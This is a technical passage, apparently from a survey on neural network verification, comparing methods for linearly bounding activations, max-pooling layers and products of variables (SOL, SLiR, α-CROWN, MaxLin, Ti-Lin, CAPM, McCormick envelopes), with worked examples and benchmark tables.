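The method must also account for the points between the samples. Let a cell extend $\delta$ to either side of its centre $x_i$. The slope of the line is also at most $L$ in absolute value, so the gap between line and curve can shrink by at most $2L\delta$ from the centre to any point in the cell. If the gap at the centre is at least that large, the line is sound throughout the cell.

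Near the point where the line touches the curve there is almost no gap, and this test would demand tiny cells. SOL therefore has a second test, based on a number $L_2$ that the second derivative never exceeds in size. It requires a gap of only

$$|f'(x_i) - m|\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2} L_2 \delta^2.$$

For the sigmoid, $L_2$ is 0.096. With $\delta = 0.1$, the first test requires a gap of 0.05, while the second requires a gap of 0.0005 at a centre where the line and the curve have the same slope.

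SOL splits every cell that fails both tests by more than an allowed amount and solves the sampled problem again. When no such cell is left, it raises the line by the allowed amount. Unlike LinSyn, SOL guarantees that the area of the result is within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. Most cells stay large, and small ones accumulate only around the touching points. In the worst case the running time grows with the square of the inverse tolerance, but in the experiments it grew only with the square of the logarithm of the inverse tolerance.

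The practical test used six networks with GELU, Swish or LogLog activations, which classified digits or small colour photographs. The share of inputs certified differed from LinSyn's by at most two percentage points, and certification took about a quarter as long as with LinSyn. Tightening the tolerance from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$ roughly tripled the running time on the digit networks but narrowed the final output bounds by less than one percent, so single lines that minimize area were evidently already close to their limit.

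### Quadratic bounds from Taylor's theorem

Derivatives also limit how far a function can stray from its tangent. For any point $x_0$ in the interval,

$$f(x) \in f(x_0) + f'(x_0)(x - x_0) + I\,(x - x_0)^2,$$

where $I$ is an interval that contains every value of $\tfrac{1}{2}f''$ on $[l, u]$. Interval arithmetic on the formula for $f''$ gives such an $I$, but *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023) warns that it can be very loose. AutoBound, the algorithm of Streeter and Dillon (2022), in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series*, goes through the formula one operation at a time instead. It uses the tightest possible enclosure for each elementary function and combines them with the rules for multiplying and composing polynomials.

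For $e^{x^2}$ on [−0.5, 0.5] with $x_0 = 0.2$, Streeter and Dillon obtain

$$1.0408 + 0.4163\,(x - 0.2) + [0.8173,\ 1.5382]\,(x - 0.2)^2.$$

These bounds are parabolas, but back-substitution needs lines. On this interval the square lies below its chord $0.29 - 0.4x$ and above its tangent at zero, $0.04 - 0.4x$. Substituting these lines for the square gives an upper line of about $-0.199x + 1.404$ and a lower line of about $0.089x + 0.990$, with an area of 0.41 between them. The best pair of lines, the constants 1 and 1.284, encloses an area of 0.28. Ordinary decomposition into a square and an exponential, with a chord and a midpoint tangent for each, gives an area of 0.29.

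The Taylor method is fully automatic and sound, but replacing the parabola with a line in the final step loses some precision. Streeter and Dillon designed the method mainly for optimization algorithms that minimize a quadratic upper bound directly. For a verifier, it is best suited to narrow intervals, where the squared term is small.

### SLiR: lines that gradient descent can tune

All these methods return one fixed pair of lines for each interval. A verifier that tunes its lines for the whole network changes every slope in every round, and each new slope needs a new proof of soundness. Calling dReal or rerunning SOL for thousands of neurons in each round would take too long. SLiR, by Kern and colleagues, applies the identity directly. Gradient descent chooses the slope, and a fast calculation finds an offset that makes the line sound, whatever the slope.

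If the line touches the curve at a single point $x^*$, the derivative of $b(m)$ is $-x^*$, because a small change of slope pivots the line about that point.

**Exact offsets.** The maximum of $f(x) - mx$ lies at an end of the interval or at a critical point, where $f'(x) = m$. If that equation has a closed solution, a few evaluations give the exact offset. For tanh the derivation is short:

$$1 - \tanh^2 x = m \;\Longrightarrow\; \tanh x = \pm\sqrt{1 - m} \;\Longrightarrow\; x = \pm\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1 - m}, \qquad 0 < m \le 1.$$

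The main text of the paper prints arctan where it should have artanh, but the appendix has the correct function. For $m = 0.5$ on [−2, 2], the correct critical point is 0.881 and the offset is 0.266. Using arctan would give a point of 0.615 and an offset of 0.240, making the line 0.026 too low to be a valid upper bound.

The same approach covers ELU and HardSwish. ELU is $x$ for positive inputs and $e^x - 1$ otherwise, and its critical point is $\ln m$. HardSwish equals $x(x+3)/6$ between −3 and 3, where its critical point is $3m - 1.5$. For functions defined in pieces, the points where the pieces meet are also candidates.

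For functions such as GELU, where the equation $\Phi(x) + x\varphi(x) = m$ has no closed-form solution, SLiR replaces the function with two piecewise linear envelopes, one upper and one lower. It builds them before tuning starts.

It first fits a chain of chords to the curve, making each as long as possible while keeping the error near $10^{-4}$. The error formula for chords allows segments about 0.03 wide around zero, where GELU's second derivative is 0.80, and longer ones where the curve is flatter. The fit uses ordinary numerical routines and need not be sound. Two rigorous searches then find how far each segment must move up to lie above the curve and how far it must move down to lie below it.

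After that, finding an offset takes little computation. On a segment of slope $\gamma$, the upper envelope minus $mx$ is linear, so its maximum is at the right end if $\gamma > m$ and at the left end otherwise. SLiR evaluates one end of each segment within $[l, u]$ and takes the largest value. The envelope is never below the function, so the offset is sound, though slightly larger than necessary. Each pair of envelopes spans the range from the smallest $l$ to the largest $u$ in a layer, so all neurons in that layer can share it. The number of rigorous searches therefore depends on the number of segments, not the number of neurons.

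**The sawtooth search.** The rigorous step uses a method that Piyavskii published in 1972. Suppose a function $g$ has the Lipschitz constant $L$ and known values at two points $x_1 < x_2$. Between them it satisfies

$$g(x) \le g(x_1) + L(x - x_1) \quad\text{and}\quad g(x) \le g(x_2) + L(x_2 - x).$$

The two lines form a tooth, and its tip is an upper limit on $g$. The method evaluates $g$ under the highest tip, which replaces that tooth with two lower ones. It repeats this until the highest tip exceeds $g$ by no more than the tolerance. It can stop at any time, because the highest tip is always a sound upper limit.

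Here $g(x) = f(x) - \gamma x$, and the standard choice for its Lipschitz constant is $L + |\gamma|$, where $L$ is now the constant of $f$. Kern and colleagues get tighter teeth by applying the constant to $f$ alone and then subtracting the exact line, so the sides rise at $L - \gamma$ and fall at $L + \gamma$. For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], again with slope 0.2043, the true maximum of $g$ is 0.527. The first standard tooth gives an upper bound of 1.387, and the improved one gives 0.640. One more evaluation lowers these bounds to 0.957 and 0.617. A second improvement uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each part of the curve, so flat stretches get flatter teeth.

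Any slope gives a sound upper line if the offset is large enough, but slopes outside the range of the upper hull's slopes give needlessly loose bounds. Let $a_{\max}$ be the hull's largest slope. A line steeper than $a_{\max}$ with the smallest sound offset touches the hull only at the left end of the interval. Rotating it clockwise about that point until its slope is $a_{\max}$ lowers it everywhere else and keeps it sound. The same argument from the right end rules out slopes below the hull's smallest slope.

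For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the remaining range of slopes is 0.105 to 0.204, which covers the slopes of the sound tangents. If the chord is a sound upper line, the hull is the chord, so there is only one slope to choose. SLiR estimates the limits of the range from sampled points on the curve and recomputes them in every round, because the input intervals tighten as the lines improve. An error in the estimate can't make a line unsound, since the offset is always computed for the slope in use.

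To keep the slope within the limits, SLiR does not tune it directly. It tunes an unrestricted number $\theta$ and sets

$$m = a_{\min} + (a_{\max} - a_{\min})\,\sigma(\theta).$$

The starting slopes come from 100 steps of gradient descent on the area between the two lines. Another 20 steps then tighten the network's output bounds.

### SLiR and α-CROWN on the same networks

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on twelve convolutional networks that Paulsen and Wang had trained, one for each of six activations on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The digit networks have hidden layers of 1,568, 784 and 256 neurons, and the photograph networks have hidden layers of 2,048, 2,048, 1,024 and 256. They used 100 images per network and skipped those the network misclassified. Every pixel could change by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range for digits and 1/255 for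 photographs. They also ran an attack to search for counterexamples. A sound verifier can prove at most the cases where the attack found none.

The counts below are for digits, before and after the 20 steps of tuning. The times are for the tuned runs.

| Activation | No counterexample found | α-CROWN | SLiR | α-CROWN, seconds | SLiR, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 64 → 70 | 72 → 75 | 3,488 | 5,794 |
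| Swish | 86 | 34 → 47 | 76 → 76 | 3,959 | 5,860 |
| Mish | 92 | 0 → 6 | 63 → 66 | 16,172 | 6,213 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 0 → 9 | 81 → 86 | 3,625 | 6,940 |
| AtanSq | 88 | 1 → 3 | 18 → 25 | 4,868 | 6,808 |
| LogLog | 85 | numerical failure | 23 → 32 | – | 4,844 |

SLiR's advantage over α-CROWN depends on how α-CROWN treats each function. For GELU, α-CROWN has hand-derived bounding lines, and SLiR is only five images ahead. The advantage is larger for Mish and LiSHT, which α-CROWN has to decompose.

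Most of this gain comes from bounding the function as a whole rather than from tuning. On Swish, SLiR's untuned lines certified 76 images, the same number as LinSyn and SOL, and 20 steps of tuning added none. On GELU, LinSyn certified 72 images and SOL 73. Tuning added nine images on LogLog and seven on AtanSq. The paper's headline figure of 7.8 times as many verified properties matches the result for LiSHT against the precomputed table, 86 to 11.

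On the photographs, the results are weak for every tool, despite the much smaller perturbation.

| Activation | No counterexample found | α-CROWN, tuned | SLiR, tuned | α-CROWN, seconds | SLiR, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 60 | 14 | 21 | 19,465 | 17,880 |
| Swish | 61 | 5 | 23 | 16,339 | 18,372 |
| Mish | 60 | 1 | 20 | 76,707 | 18,806 |
| LiSHT | 56 | 0 | 0 | 17,899 | 21,328 |
| AtanSq | 59 | 3 | 16 | 29,602 | 19,300 |
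| LogLog | 39 | numerical failure | 28 | – | 11,888 |

SLiR proved 108 of the 335 cases still open after the attack, compared with 360 of 538 on digits. Tuning never proved more than two extra images per network. Kern and colleagues suggest that the neurons' input intervals may be narrower here, which would leave less room to adjust the slopes. In that case, the remaining looseness would come from using single lines, and better slopes would not remove it.

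Sigmoid and tanh are a fairer test of the tuning itself, because α-CROWN has hand-derived lines for both. On two digit-classification networks with six layers of 500 neurons, both tools certified 33 images for sigmoid after tuning, and for tanh α-CROWN certified 20 and SLiR 21. Before tuning, SLiR had led 16 to 10 on tanh. With exact critical points, SLiR took longer than α-CROWN, at 4,966 seconds against 3,185 for sigmoid and 4,953 against 3,579 for tanh. With envelopes instead, its tanh run took 11,364 seconds and certified the same number of images.

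Kern and colleagues also removed parts of SLiR one at a time and repeated the digit experiment. The complete method certified 360 images across the six networks. It certified 356 without the two improvements to Piyavskii's search, 346 when it tuned the slope directly instead of tuning $\theta$, and 340 when the slopes could range over all values of $f'$ on the interval instead of those of the hull.

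### Choosing a method

Before using any of these tools, it is worth checking whether the function is a familiar one in disguise. LiSHT is an example, because

$$x \tanh x = \mathrm{SiLU}(2x) - x.$$

If $ax + b$ is an upper or lower bound for SiLU on $[2l, 2u]$, then $(2a - 1)x + b$ is the same type of bound for LiSHT on $[l, u]$. The rules for SiLU therefore cover LiSHT completely, without the decomposition that limited α-CROWN to nine images.

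Hand-derived lines are still the best choice for common activations when speed matters. On the digit network with GELU, α-CROWN's initial lines certified 64 images in 6.7 seconds, while SLiR's certified 72 in 647 seconds. A sensible approach is to try the hand-derived lines first and use the slower method only on the images they fail to certify. However, hand-derived lines take more programming effort. The relaxations for the activations that both tools support take 1,340 lines of code in α-CROWN and 154 in SLiR.

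The best method for a new function of one variable depends on whether $f'(x) = m$ has a closed-form solution. If it does, exact offsets are both the simplest and the tightest option, and gradient descent can tune the slopes. Otherwise, SOL is enough for fixed lines, and SLiR's envelopes are worth the extra work when the fixed lines fail by a small margin.

A precomputed table is worth building when many networks share one unusual activation and their input intervals stay within the table's range. The table takes hours to build, and its bounding lines have no free parameter to tune. Decomposition needs no preparation and works well when the parts of a formula depend on different variables, as in recurrent networks. Decomposition should be the last resort when the same variable appears in several parts, as in Swish or Mish.

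## Bounding the maximum of several inputs

A max-pooling layer shrinks an image by replacing each small patch of values, often two by two, with its largest value. Many image classifiers use max-pooling, but the designers of verifiers neglected it for a long time. *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists several systems whose designers derived bounds for max-pooling but tested only networks without it.

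Like ReLU, the maximum is piecewise linear, but with $n$ inputs it has $n$ linear pieces, one for each possible winner.

The upper bound is harder than the lower one. The tightest upper bound is the upper hull, which is a surface when there are several inputs. Because the maximum is convex, its values at the corners of the input box determine this surface. The box has 16 corners for a two-by-two patch and 512 for a three-by-three patch, and the surface can have many flat faces. Back-substitution can use only one plane, so the verifier has to choose one.

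### When one input always wins

Suppose each input $x_q$ lies in $[l_q, u_q]$. If some input $x_i$ satisfies $l_i \ge u_q$ for every other $q$, then the maximum is $x_i$ throughout the box. The lower and upper planes are then both $x_i$, so the layer adds no error.

This test can miss cases. If the inputs are $z + 1$ and $z$, with $z$ in [0, 3], the first is always larger, but their intervals [1, 4] and [0, 3] overlap. A verifier can detect such cases by bounding the difference of the two inputs with back-substitution, which requires an extra pass for each pair it checks.

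### Lower and upper planes

The maximum is at least as large as each input, so any single $x_q$ is a sound lower bound. Any weighted average of the inputs with non-negative weights that add up to 1 is also sound, and gradient descent can tune these weights. Without tuning, the input with the largest midpoint is the best choice by volume, because it equals the maximum at the centre of the box and no sound lower plane can be higher there.

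DeepPoly uses the constant $\max_q u_q$ as the upper bound. This bound is sound, but it discards all information about how the output depends on the inputs.

MaxLin, from Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, keeps the dependence on one input. Let $i$ and $j$ be the inputs with the largest and second-largest upper ends. If input $i$ does not always win, the upper plane is

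$$P(x) = u_j + \frac{u_i - u_j}{u_i - l_i}\,(x_i - l_i).$$

The proof has two steps, one for the inputs other than $i$ and one for $x_i$ itself.

1. The fraction and $x_i - l_i$ are both non-negative, so $P(x) \ge u_j$. Every input other than $i$ is at most $u_j$, so the plane is never below any of them.
2. Subtracting $x_i$ gives

$$P(x) - x_i = \frac{(u_j - l_i)(u_i - x_i)}{u_i - l_i}.$$

This is non-negative because $u_j > l_i$. (Otherwise input $i$ would always win, and the exact case would apply.)

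### An example with two inputs

Take $x_1 \in [-1, 4]$ and $x_2 \in [1, 3]$. The midpoints are 1.5 and 2, so the lower bound is $x_2$. The largest upper end is 4 and the second-largest is 3, so MaxLin's upper plane is

$$0.2(x_1 + 1) + 3.$$

It rises from 3 at $x_1 = -1$ to 4 at $x_1 = 4$, whereas DeepPoly's bound is 4 everywhere.

A verifier without a rule for the maximum can use the identity $\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. Here $x_1 - x_2$ lies in [−4, 3], and the chord of ReLU on this interval gives

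$$\max(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; x_2 + \tfrac{3}{7}(x_1 - x_2 + 4) = \tfrac{1}{7}(3x_1 + 4x_2 + 12).$$

At the corner (4, 3) this plane reaches about 5.14, although the maximum never exceeds 4. The plane is loose because ReLU's chord depends only on the difference $x_1 - x_2$, not on the value of $x_2$ that is added back.

### One formula for the upper planes

These upper bounds all belong to one family. Choose any threshold $t$ that is at least as large as every $l_q$. Then

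$$\max_q x_q \;\le\; t + \sum_q \mathrm{ReLU}(x_q - t) \;\le\; t + \sum_{q:\,u_q > t} \frac{u_q - t}{u_q - l_q}\,(x_q - l_q).$$

The first inequality holds because, if the largest input exceeds $t$, its own ReLU term adds the difference. The second inequality replaces each ReLU with its chord. Setting $t = u_i$ gives DeepPoly's constant, and $t = u_j$ gives MaxLin's plane.

Ti-Lin, whose rule for S-shaped functions appeared earlier, also has a rule for pooling. Xiao, Chen and colleagues state it as four cases in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*. Apart from the exact case, they amount to setting $t$ to the greater of the third-largest upper end and the largest lower end. With two inputs there is no third upper end, so $t$ is the largest lower end, which is 1 in the example.

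| Upper bound | $t$ | Height at (−1, 1) | Height at the centre | Height at (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly: $4$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MaxLin: $0.2(x_1+1)+3$ | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| ReLU chord: $\tfrac17(3x_1+4x_2+12)$ | 1.86 | 1.86 | 3.5 | 5.14 |
| Ti-Lin: $0.6(x_1+1)+x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| True maximum | – | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The last three planes equal the true maximum at the other two corners, (−1, 3) and (4, 1), so they differ only in their tilt about the line through these points. MaxLin's plane is also exact at the corner where both inputs are highest, and Ti-Lin's is exact at the corner where both are lowest.

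Two older methods choose their planes differently. CNN-Cert, a verifier for convolutional networks, uses a plane through $n$ particular points. 3DCertify, a verifier for networks that classify 3D point clouds, applies the double description method, which converts a list of corner points into a list of faces. It then searches these faces for the best upper plane, which makes it slower than methods that use an explicit formula.

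### Least volume, with and without the activation

For a function of several inputs, the neuron-wise tightest bounds are the planes with the least volume between them. The volume under a plane, like the area under a line, depends only on its height at the centre of the input region, so the best upper plane is the valid one with the lowest height there.

Every sound upper plane has a height of at least $(u_i + u_j)/2$ at the centre of the input box, for any two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$. The maximum is at least $u_i$ at a corner where $x_i = u_i$ and $x_j = l_j$, and at least $u_j$ at the opposite corner, where $x_i = l_i$ and $x_j = u_j$. The plane must be at least this high at each, and its height at the centre is the average of its heights at those corners.

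Ti-Lin's plane reaches this limit, and Xiao, Chen and colleagues prove that it has the least volume. MaxLin's plane reaches it too. For any $t$ from Ti-Lin's threshold to MaxLin's, only inputs $i$ and $j$ contribute to the sum at the centre, each with half its range above $t$:

$$t + \tfrac12(u_i - t) + \tfrac12(u_j - t) = \tfrac12(u_i + u_j).$$

The threshold cancels. Ti-Lin and MaxLin are therefore the two ends of a range of planes with equal, minimal volume.

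MaxLin is designed for a different criterion. Pooling usually follows an activation, so the MaxLin paper considers the volume of the two operations together, measured over the activation's inputs. It calls a bound with the smallest such volume block-wise tightest, and claims this property for MaxLin's upper plane when the activation is ReLU with the chord as its upper line.

Their proof drops the plane's constant term, but the conclusion holds if the pooling intervals are ReLU's exact output ranges. ReLU followed by pooling is $\max(0, x_1, \dots, x_n)$, so the argument with opposite corners still applies. At the midpoint of an unstable interval, ReLU's chord has height $u/2$, which is also the midpoint of the output range $[0, u]$. MaxLin's combined bound therefore again has height $(u_i + u_j)/2$ at the centre, as does Ti-Lin's, so block-wise tightness doesn't separate the two methods under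 these conditions.

MaxLin's and Ti-Lin's planes differ in how much error they pass on from earlier layers. Suppose two ReLU outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ have the ranges [0, 4] and [0, 3]. MaxLin's plane is then $0.25y_1 + 3$ and Ti-Lin's is $y_1 + y_2$. If the upper bounds on both ReLU outputs are 0.1 too high, MaxLin's result rises by 0.025 and Ti-Lin's by 0.2.

Loose lower limits have a similar effect. If the inputs of both ReLUs go down to −1 and the verifier uses lower lines of slope 1, it may record [−1, 4] and [−1, 3] as their output ranges. The combined bound's height at the centre is then 3.6 for MaxLin and 4.5 for Ti-Lin, instead of 3.5 for both. This may explain why Xiao and colleagues measured a smaller average volume for MaxLin than for its four competitors on randomly drawn intervals, with both ReLU and sigmoid.

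The advantage can reverse once branch and bound has split the ReLUs and made them exact, because less error from earlier layers is then passed on. Ti-Lin's plane keeps the dependence on a second input, and that dependence may cancel against other terms. Xiao and colleagues report that Ti-Lin certified up to 28.6 percentage points more inputs than MaxLin. They attribute its advantage after splitting to smaller volume, but by the formula above, the volumes for pooling alone are equal.

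### How much MaxLin gains

The main MaxLin experiment used CNN-Cert's verification code for all three methods and changed only the bounds on pooling. It covered 15 networks and three measures of perturbation size. MaxLin certified the largest average radius in all 45 settings. The table shows some of the results for the case where each pixel can change independently by up to the radius.

| Data and network | Neurons | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
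|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 5 layers | 52,872 | 0.01288 | 0.01817 | 0.02712 |
| Handwritten digits, 8 layers | 56,912 | 0.00847 | 0.01221 | 0.01666 |
| Handwritten digits, 3 layers with sigmoid | 8,080 | 0.01684 | 0.02042 | 0.02567 |
| Colour photographs, 5 layers | 71,880 | 0.00115 | 0.00146 | 0.00169 |
| Photographs in 200 classes, 7 layers | 703,512 | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 |

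The largest gains, in the first row, are 111 percent over CNN-Cert and 49 percent over Ti-Lin. Computing times were similar, at about three hours per image on the largest network. Each average covers only 10 images.

The comparison with Ti-Lin is less certain than the one with CNN-Cert. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues published higher radii for Ti-Lin than the MaxLin paper reports. The networks appear to be the same, because the CNN-Cert results in the two papers match exactly. For the four-layer digit network, the 2022 radius for Ti-Lin is 0.02569, whereas the MaxLin paper gives 0.01837 for Ti-Lin and 0.02083 for MaxLin. With the 2022 figures, Ti-Lin would beat MaxLin on two of the five digit networks with four to eight layers, and on all five networks for colour photographs.

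In a second experiment, MaxLin was built into the code behind DeepPoly and 3DCertify. On one convolutional digit network, the average radius was 0.0028 with DeepPoly's bounds, 0.0032 with 3DCertify's and 0.0045 with MaxLin's. On the other ten networks, MaxLin's radius was 14 to 35 percent larger than DeepPoly's. It was only 1 to 6 percent larger than 3DCertify's, except on a sigmoid network, where it was 1.4 percent smaller. MaxLin was faster than 3DCertify on every network, by a factor of 1.2 to 5.1, and took about as long as DeepPoly.

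Networks with large pools are harder to certify. PointNet, which classifies an object from a cloud of points in space, pools over all the points. With 64 points, MaxLin certified 48 percent of the objects, compared with 41 percent for 3DCertify, 36 for Ti-Lin and 33 for DeepPoly. With 128 points, the figures fell to 15, 11, 2 and 5 percent, in the same order. With 256 points, no method certified more than 4.5 percent.

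Xiao, Chen and colleagues ran the current version of Ti-Lin in DeepPoly's verifier on 18 networks, and it matched or beat the older methods, DeepPoly and 3DCertify, on all of them. On an eight-layer digit network, it certified 77.8 percent of the images, compared with 70.7 percent for 3DCertify and 38.4 percent for DeepPoly.

### Comparing the inputs in pairs

CAPM avoids a special rule for pooling by extending the identity for two inputs to a chain. It starts with $M_0 = 0$, which is safe because its pooling layers follow ReLU and have no negative inputs, and then computes

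$$M_q = M_{q-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_q - M_{q-1}), \qquad q = 1, \dots, n.$$

Each $M_q$ is the largest of the first $q$ inputs, so $M_n$ is the pool's output. A method for ReLU networks can then handle the whole layer. Running back-substitution for every intermediate ReLU would be slow, so CAPM computes the range of $x_q - M_{q-1}$ by subtracting known intervals.

The approximation errors add up along the chain. For four inputs in [0, 4], [0, 3], [0, 2] and [0, 1], MaxLin's plane has height 3.5 at the centre. The chain of chords gives 4.10 if it processes the inputs in this order and 4.01 in the reverse order. Both are slightly worse by volume than DeepPoly's constant bound of 4, although the chain's bound still depends on the inputs.

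Bai and colleagues compared CAPM with DeepPoly and PRIMA, a verifier that bounds several neurons jointly. The following results use 100 correctly classified images of handwritten digits per network. One of the networks was trained adversarially, meaning its training data included images altered to make it misclassify them.

| Network | Perturbation | Verified: DeepPoly / PRIMA / CAPM | Seconds per image: DeepPoly / PRIMA / CAPM |
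|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.03 | 40 / 79 / 65 | 9.5 / 230 / 1.1 |
| Small, adversarial training | 0.04 | 53 / 85 / 84 | 8.2 / 150 / 2.0 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 95 / 96 / 93 | 10.7 / 15.4 / 4.7 |
| Large | 0.01 | 86 / 86 / 73 | 1,493 / 5,560 / 338 |

CAPM was always the fastest of the three, but on the large network it verified 13 fewer images than DeepPoly. It verified far more colour photographs than the other two. On the small network at a perturbation of 0.0024, for example, it verified 87.5 percent of the images, compared with 26 percent for PRIMA and 25 percent for DeepPoly. These results compare whole verifiers, so they do not isolate the effect of the pooling bound.

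CAPM verified 66 to 97 percent of images and α,β-CROWN verified 0 to 37 percent, but this gap is weak evidence that CAPM's bounds are tighter. Bai and colleagues counted an image as unverified whenever α,β-CROWN needed branch and bound, because that step took too much memory or more than five minutes per image.

In another test, Xiao, Chen and colleagues compared Ti-Lin, which bounds the maximum directly, with OSIP's approach of converting pooling into ReLU layers. Ti-Lin certified up to 65 percentage points more inputs and was up to 421 times faster. A verifier that supports planes in several inputs should therefore use a direct bound. The pairwise chain is mainly useful for adding pooling to a tool that can handle only ReLU.

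### Using several planes at once

In the two-input example, MaxLin's and Ti-Lin's planes are the two faces of the upper hull. A verifier that used both would have the tightest possible upper bound for independent inputs, and the volume between that bound and the true maximum would shrink by 31 percent. Planes that link several pools or activations can tighten the bound further, because inputs from neighbouring patches of an image usually depend on each other.

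However, back-substitution is then no longer enough. The number of combinations of planes doubles with every pool, as it does with two lower lines for ReLU, so the verifier needs a linear programming solver or a similar method to use all the planes together. The number of planes needed for a joint bound can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons. On the small digit network, PRIMA verified almost twice as many images as DeepPoly but took 24 times as long. On the large one, it verified no more images than DeepPoly and took almost four times as long.

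It takes less computation to keep one plane per pool and tune the threshold $t$ by gradient descent, since every permitted value gives a sound bound. The verifier can then use joint bounds only for the ReLUs. Xiao, Ma and colleagues tested joint ReLU bounds with MaxLin's fixed plane for pooling on a network for colour photographs. They compared this combination with ERAN, the framework that contains DeepPoly, using joint bounds for ReLU and ERAN's own pooling bounds. The combination with MaxLin certified up to 6.1 percentage points more images and was up to 1.9 times faster.

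### Replacing the pooling layer

Average pooling and strided convolution are both linear. Average pooling replaces each patch with its mean, and a strided convolution computes weighted sums of patches, moving more than one pixel at a time. Back-substitution therefore handles both exactly, with no planes to choose. If a strided convolution comes with an extra activation, the verifier has to bound that activation.

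Replacing max-pooling is the simpler remedy when the network has not been trained yet, or when retraining takes little compute and the new version is accurate enough. It is most attractive for large pools, where even MaxLin certifies little. Replacement does not help with a network that is already in use and cannot change, because a proof about the new network does not apply to the old one.

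## Bounding the product of two variables

A product of two values that both depend on the input is not linear, unlike an affine layer. It is also neither convex nor concave, so the rule for chords and tangents does not apply.

Such products occur in several architectures. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a cell state $c$ from each step to the next. In the notation of Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, step $k$ computes

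$$c_k = f_k\,c_{k-1} + i_k\,g_k, \qquad a_k = o_k \tanh(c_k).$$

The gates $f$, $i$ and $o$ are sigmoids of affine functions of the current input and the previous output $a_{k-1}$, and $g$ is the tanh of another such function. Every term is a product of two uncertain quantities when the input can vary.

Attention layers in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, multiply variables in two places. They compute a query, a key and a value vector for each word, and score how relevant word $j$ is to word $i$ by the dot product of query $i$ and key $j$. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights, and the layer sums the value vectors multiplied by these weights. Many language models also have gated layers, which multiply an activation of one affine function by another affine function.

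The property being verified can also contain products. Shi and colleagues used GenBaB to check whether a network that plans the output of power plants satisfies the constraints of an AC power grid, which involve products, squares and sines.

### Four planes from four inequalities

Let $x$ lie in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$. The differences $x - l_x$, $u_x - x$, $y - l_y$ and $u_y - y$ are then non-negative, and so is the product of either $x$ difference with either $y$ difference. Expanding these four products and solving for $xy$ gives two lower and two upper planes.

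| Non-negative product | Bound on $xy$ |
|---|---|
| $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ | $xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y$ |
| $(u_x - x)(u_y - y)$ | $xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y$ |
| $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$ | $xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$ |
| $(u_x - x)(y - l_y)$ | $xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y$ |

Together they form the McCormick envelope, which Garth McCormick published in 1976 as a tool for global optimization. Each plane's error, the gap between it and $xy$, equals the non-negative product in the left column.

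Take $x \in [-1, 2]$ and $y \in [0, 3]$, a rectangle of area 9.

| Plane | Gap to $xy$ | Largest gap | Extreme value of the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower: $-y$ | $(x+1)\,y$ | 9 at (2, 3) | −3 |
| Lower: $3x + 2y - 6$ | $(2-x)(3-y)$ | 9 at (−1, 0) | −9 |
| Upper: $3x - y + 3$ | $(x+1)(3-y)$ | 9 at (2, 0) | 9 |
| Upper: $2y$ | $(2-x)\,y$ | 9 at (−1, 3) | 6 |

The true range of $xy$ is [−3, 6]. Two of the planes extend well beyond this range, so a verifier should also compute the product's range by interval arithmetic and keep the tighter lower and upper bounds.

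A single plane has a largest error of $A$, the area of the rectangle. Using the better of the two lower planes at each point reduces the largest error to $A/4$. Let $s$ and $t$ be the positions of $x$ and $y$ within their intervals, as fractions from 0 to 1. The gaps between $xy$ and the two planes are $A\,st$ and $A(1-s)(1-t)$. If $s + t \le 1$, the first gap is the smaller, and $st$ is at most 1/4. If $s + t > 1$, the same argument applies to the second. In the example, the largest error is at the centre (0.5, 1.5), where $xy$ is 0.75 and both lower planes are at −1.5, a gap of 2.25. Averaged over the rectangle, the error is $A/4$ for one plane and $A/12$ for the better of the two.

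When $x$ and $y$ vary independently, no other linear lower bound can improve on the pair $-y$ and $3x + 2y - 6$. The plane $-y$ equals $xy$ at three corners, (−1, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 3), so no sound lower plane can be higher anywhere in the triangle between them. The plane $3x + 2y - 6$ equals $xy$ at the corners of the other triangle, so no sound lower plane can be higher there either. Back-substitution, however, can use only one lower plane for the product.

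### Equal volume, different output bounds

Volume cannot decide which plane to keep. As with the maximum, the volume under a plane depends only on its height at the centre, and both lower planes have height −1.5 there. So does every mixture

$$(1 - \alpha)(-y) + \alpha\,(3x + 2y - 6), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

which is sound because an average of two lower bounds is a lower bound. No sound lower plane can be higher at the centre, since the product is 0 at (2, 0) and −3 at the opposite corner (−1, 3), and the average of these is −1.5.

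The mixtures also include every lower plane worth considering. A plane's heights at two opposite corners of a rectangle add up to the same total as its heights at the other two. We can therefore raise any sound lower plane to the product's height at (2, 0) and (−1, 3) without lowering it or making it unsound at the other two corners, and the resulting plane is a mixture.

The best value of $\alpha$ depends on how the rest of the network uses the product. The following table gives lower bounds on three expressions over the same rectangle.

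| Expression | True minimum | With $-y$ | With $3x+2y-6$ | With the equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy + x$ | −4 | −4 | −10 | −5.5 |
| $xy - 3x$ | −6 | −9 | −6 | −6 |
| $xy - 2x - y$ | −4 | −10 | −7 | −5.5 |

All the planes have the same average gap, but the resulting bounds differ by up to 6. In the last row, the minimum occurs at both (2, 0) and (−1, 3), where every mixture is exact. The mixture with $\alpha = 2/3$ reduces the expression to the constant −4, which is the true minimum, while either plane alone gives a much looser bound.

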